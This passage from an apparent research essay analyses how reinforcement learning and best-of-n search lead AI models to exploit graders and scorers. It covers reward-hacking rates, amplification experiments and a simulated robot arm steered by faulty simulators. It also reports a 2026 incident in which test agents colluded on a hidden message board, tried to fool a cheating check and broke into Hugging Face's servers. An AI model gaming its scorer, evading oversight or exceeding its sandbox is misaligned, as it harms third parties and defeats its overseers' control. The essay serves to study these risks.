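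Telling the model not to hack nearly halved the hacking rate for Mythos Preview but barely lowered it for Opus 4.6. In an older METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. Clear instructions hardly lower the rate for some trained models, although they should if the prior keeps search near intended solutions.

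The drop from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers can also train a model to avoid exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. METR adds that a model with fewer visible exploits may have become better at hiding them. Both warnings matter more for search because it samples many more answers than an evaluation does.

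### Amplified exploits or a habit of looking for them

Reinforcement learning could raise exploit rates by reinforcing particular exploits that the model already writes occasionally, or by teaching the model to look for weaknesses in any scorer it faces.

Amplification alone can make an exploit much more common. In the derivation given earlier, ideal training with a pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly 4% of the time, writes an exploit 1% of the time and otherwise fails. If training removes all the failures, the exploit's rate rises to 20%, which was already its share of the passing answers. On an easy task that the model solves honestly 80% of the time, the same training would raise the exploit's rate only from 1% to about 1.2%.

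Real training departs from this ideal because the same weights are used for every task. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied the effect in a small network that multiplies single digits. The task had only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so every probability could be calculated exactly. The scorer accepted one wrong answer per problem as well as the right one, and the experiment varied how many problems had the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted answers. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose to 16% when all the problems shared one.

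A wrong answer gains probability on problems that accept it and loses probability on those that reject it, and shared weights spread both effects to the other problems. In a simplified version of their analysis, the direction depends on the sign of

u − V

where u is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and V is the share of the model's answers that pass. An exploit that works on 60% of problems therefore tends to spread while the model passes 20% of the time and to shrink once it passes 80%. This fits the finding of Lyu and colleagues that models learned to exploit judges only on hard problems.

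The 16% figure is uncertain, because the ten runs varied widely and the median run ended slightly below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, though, all ten runs amplified the shared wrong answer, by 60 percentage points on average. When each problem had its own weights, it made no difference whether the wrong answer was shared. Training may therefore favour exploits that work almost everywhere, such as a phrase that a judge always accepts, over a trick that passes one faulty test.

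In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found little amplification of any kind. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks with about three tests each and compared it with a copy trained with about a hundred tests per task. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong settled within the first few training steps and did not grow over 400 steps. The model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. Two other small models gave similar results. But these programs looked like honest mistakes that happened to pass the tests, and they may behave differently from deliberate exploits.

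*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a model exploited the grader in 0.0% of coding tasks before reinforcement learning and in 49.8% afterwards. Training could have amplified a rare exploit rather than created a new one, because it can reinforce only answers that the model produces. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers would show up as 0.0% in most tests, but it would occur about once every 40 steps in training with 256 answers per step.

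Some of the evidence for a general habit comes from a model that Beigi and colleagues trained to exploit incomplete tests. They took a version that already used several exploits, blocked all but one, and continued training. Within 60 steps, the remaining exploit made up 85% to 91% of the cheating, and the model could explain this exploit 12 to 17 steps before using it widely. Beigi and colleagues describe this as adapting to the new scorer, but amplification predicts the same shift because the remaining exploit was still earning rewards.

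In their experiment with the complete test suite, the model's exploit rate fell to 3% after 80 steps of sound rewards. This made single answers safer, but a best-of-100 search against the old, incomplete tests would still draw at least one working exploit 95% of the time if that rate applied to every task.

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero summarizes, comes closer to isolating a habit. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users and developers prefer and what the grader rewards, then looked at cases where the grader and human instructions conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so at later stages of training. Amplifying a few known tricks would not obviously make a model follow new information about what a grader rewards.

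A clean test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning on a scorer with a flaw invented after the training. If training only amplifies old exploits, a large enough sample from the earlier version should contain every approach the later version uses, in similar proportions among the answers that pass. Exploit rates should also rise little on scorers unlike those used in training. If training instead teaches the model to look for flaws, the later version should read the scorer's code more often, even on tasks it can do honestly, and find exploits that the earlier version almost never writes.

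The prompts could also describe a flaw that the scorer doesn't have. A model that looks for weaknesses would try to exploit it and get no reward, while one that only repeats rewarded tricks would ignore the description.

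## Whether exploits found by search fail harmlessly or act on the world

A risk forecast needs to cover what exploits do as well as how often they occur. A mathematics solution padded with repetitive lines wastes some compute, but a program that gets its score by breaking into somebody else's server can do real damage.

### Nonsense or effective plans

The alignment researchers who argued over sampling and maximization also disagreed about whether exploits would fail harmlessly. One expected that a system pushed towards extremely improbable outputs would mostly fail or produce nonsense, because of the optimizer's curse. The researcher who gave the derivation accepted that this could happen but thought it depended on the system's capability, and that strong selection in a more capable system might find plans with robust effects on the world.

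In a thought experiment from the same debate, an exploit can be either harmless or dangerous. A boy always picks the plan that his mental model of his mother would grade highest. He may discover that scribbling strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head makes this model return a grade of ten million, which hurts nobody. He may also find a plan that involves building a superintelligent program to persuade his mother to grade him highly, which could hurt many people.

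The optimizer's curse doesn't settle the disagreement, because a plan can fail at its intended task and still have large effects.

### What an exploit has to do to score

A process reward model or a judge usually grades text, so an exploit only has to look good to the grader. The symbol "{" fools some judges and has no other effect. Text that exploits a grader causes harm only if somebody acts on it, for example by following a convincing but wrong answer.

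When a simulator or learned world model grades predicted consequences, an exploit can depend on a wrong prediction, like the plan that was supposed to make a humanoid robot float in midair. Such a plan won't work, but trying it may still be dangerous, because a real robot could fall on someone.

Other scorers run the candidate and measure what happens. A program that tries to overwrite its tests gains nothing unless it finds the right file and has permission to change it. Selection discards failed attempts and keeps successful ones, so the chance of finding a working exploit depends heavily on the proposer's capability. Suppose a model tries to tamper with its scorer in 1% of draws. A search with 1,000 draws has about a 1% chance of finding a working exploit if one attempt in a thousand works, and about a 63% chance if one in ten works.

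When a search runs candidates to grade them, it can also cause harm before it selects one. Suppose one candidate in a thousand damages something when it runs. A search that runs 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of causing damage, whichever candidate it returns. A search that grades the same candidates as text and runs only the winner causes damage only if the winner is harmful. The server crashes in the AlphaEvolve runs happened during scoring, so checking the final result would not have prevented them.

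An exploit is therefore more likely to be nonsense when the scorer evaluates text, and more likely to act effectively on the world when the scorer measures what running programs do. Robot control is an intermediate case because the scorer relies on predictions, but the robot carries out the highest-scoring action.

### Robot actions chosen by a faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. π0.5, a vision-language-action model with fixed weights, controlled the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. In 60 cases from LIBERO-Safety, a set of simulated tasks, the arm had to move household objects while gripping them properly and avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands.

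At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted the result of each over five control steps and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The arm then carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

Khattar and colleagues then introduced errors into the scorer only. One version added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. Another assumed the arm responded more weakly to commands than it did, and a third assumed it responded more strongly. The table shows how often the arm completed the task without breaking a safety constraint, and how often it broke at least one.

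| Scorer | Sequences per decision | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Errors in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, search with a faulty scorer did no worse than no search. The scorer's errors mainly reduced the benefits of search. Averaged over the three faulty scorers, search kept about half of the gain in safe completion and only a fifth of the reduction in violations.

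Some groups of tasks did much worse. On the hardest human-safety tasks, with a scorer that predicted too strong a response, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% when the number of sequences increased from 30 to 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each figure comes from only 50 runs. The predicted score also fell over this range, so this is not a clear case of search finding inflated scores.

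Search failed harmlessly in one task and harmfully in another. In the first, the arm had to place a frying pan, and the scorer had errors in the objects' positions. As the number of sequences rose from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen actions rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while their accurate score stayed near zero. The arm rarely finished the task, but it broke no constraints. In the second, the arm had to place a banana, and the scorer predicted too weak a response. The arm completed the task in all ten runs at each setting, but it broke a constraint in four runs with 5 sequences and in eight with 50.

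A search can choose an unsafe action for two reasons. The scorer may predict the violation but give more weight to progress on the task, which can happen even with an accurate scorer. Or it may fail to predict the violation. Khattar and colleagues counted these missed violations separately on 40 of the cases. As the search grew, the count rose from 17 to 50 with the scorer that predicted too weak a response, and from 16 to 42 with the one that predicted too strong a response.

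For the scorer with position errors, the researchers reused saved decisions and considered only actions that the scorer predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 sequences to 161 with 75. The count for 5 sequences leaves out 268 decisions where no sequence was predicted to be safe. Those decisions were risky, so leaving them out may explain part of the rise. Even so, a safety filter cannot remove a violation that its simulator fails to predict.

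Khattar and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights on safety and progress. For the scorer with position errors, the best-fitting weight on safety was zero, presumably because its safety predictions were too unreliable to help. Safe completion rose by about two percentage points, but violations also rose slightly. Soft best-of-n improved results with the other two scorers, but by little enough that the gains could be due to chance.

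*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, requires that a scorer used to approve a robot's actions have no wrongly scored region that a search can reach. A learned prior makes many such regions hard to reach, but in this experiment, 75 draws from a model trained to produce sensible movements were enough to reach some of them. All the tests took place in simulation, so it is unknown how often such errors would injure people.

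### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

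Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their records for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

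The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, about 60 joined mainly to learn how the scorer worked or get its code, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely and warn that the AI agents they relied on made errors.

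OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared, so submitting the strings would have earned full marks without the break-in. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the break-in helped the agents find a general way to fool the scorer. This complicates the idea that an exploit must work in order to score, because the agents' beliefs about the scorer led them to carry out a successful break-in that the real scorer did not reward.

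OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did avoid shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's servers, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

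### Why the break-in is a weak test of search

The incident shows that language-model agents can do harm while trying to satisfy a scorer. It is much weaker evidence about what best-of-n sampling from a pretrained model would find.

Reinforcement learning had already changed the models. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found that it had sometimes earned rewards by copying a hidden reference answer or by probing its environment for unintended tools. Such probing became more frequent during one of the training runs. Training had also reinforced agents' use of improvised message boards.

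The agents also had tools, large budgets and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. A model that can only write text, such as an essay or a proof, can't log in to a server. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that using its production instructions and software could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure more than 100-fold. Any estimate of how likely a model is to do this therefore applies only to the setup in which it was tested.

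Sharing results has the largest effect on the odds that a search succeeds. Suppose an attack has three steps and an agent working alone has a 1% chance of discovering each one. Its chance of discovering all three is one in a million, so 1,200 isolated agents have about a 0.1% chance of producing a complete attack. But about 12 of those agents will find each step, so if they share every discovery, the group will almost certainly have all three.

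Sharing can also change what each agent does. Wijk and colleagues report that 533 agents were already active on the message board when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack. Tests of individual agents without the board could not have measured that response. The attack's spread resembles the spread of one false proof through AlphaVerus's examples.

But AlphaVerus used an external verifier to decide which proofs to keep. At Hugging Face, the agents decided for themselves which discoveries to build on, and no search algorithm ranked their attacks. The incident supports the view that language models try to work out what a scorer checks, but we can't tell from it how much of that tendency came from pretraining.

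### Severity in old and new cases

Most of the old exploits had no effect outside a simulator. The table compares a few of them with newer cases.

| Case | Did a search select it? | What it affected | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldt's braking controllers | Yes | Simulated aircraft | Useless controllers |
| Vibrating soft robots | Yes | Simulated creatures | Movement impossible in reality |
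| Evolved circuit that acted as a radio | Yes | A physical circuit | Amplified signals from nearby computers |
| Padded mathematics solutions | Yes | Text | Wasted compute |
| Overlong test attacks | Yes | Servers running a language model | Crashes |
| Banana placement | Yes | Simulated robot arm | Safety violations in eight of ten runs |
| Hugging Face break-in | No | A company's production systems | Unauthorized access and copied data |

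The most severe case is the only one that no search selected. Of the others, the server crashes were probably the most disruptive. Language-model search has produced exploits that reach beyond the candidate's own code, such as the programs that inspected the call stack for their evaluator, but the reported harm has so far been small.

The exploits found by earlier search systems were mild partly because those systems could propose only limited kinds of solutions. A simulated creature's genetic code may specify the lengths of its limbs, but it has no instruction for opening a network connection. Even Ofria's digital organisms, which evaded their test, could not affect anything outside their digital world.

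People also chose not to use many of the results. Feldt's controllers would have been dangerous if someone had installed them on a real aircraft. A GenProg patch that deleted a security check could have caused harm if a maintainer had accepted it. The earlier cases are therefore weak evidence of how severe an exploit can be once a system carries out its own winning candidates.

Publicity also affects the comparison, because a break-in at a large company attracts investigators, while thousands of searches that return padding or a wrong answer go unreported. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, although many of the others may never have found the board.

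OpenAI meant to confine its agents as the old simulators confined their creatures. The confinement failed because the agents could all reach a service for installing software, which had security flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. Coding agents often need such a service to do their job, unlike simulated walking robots.
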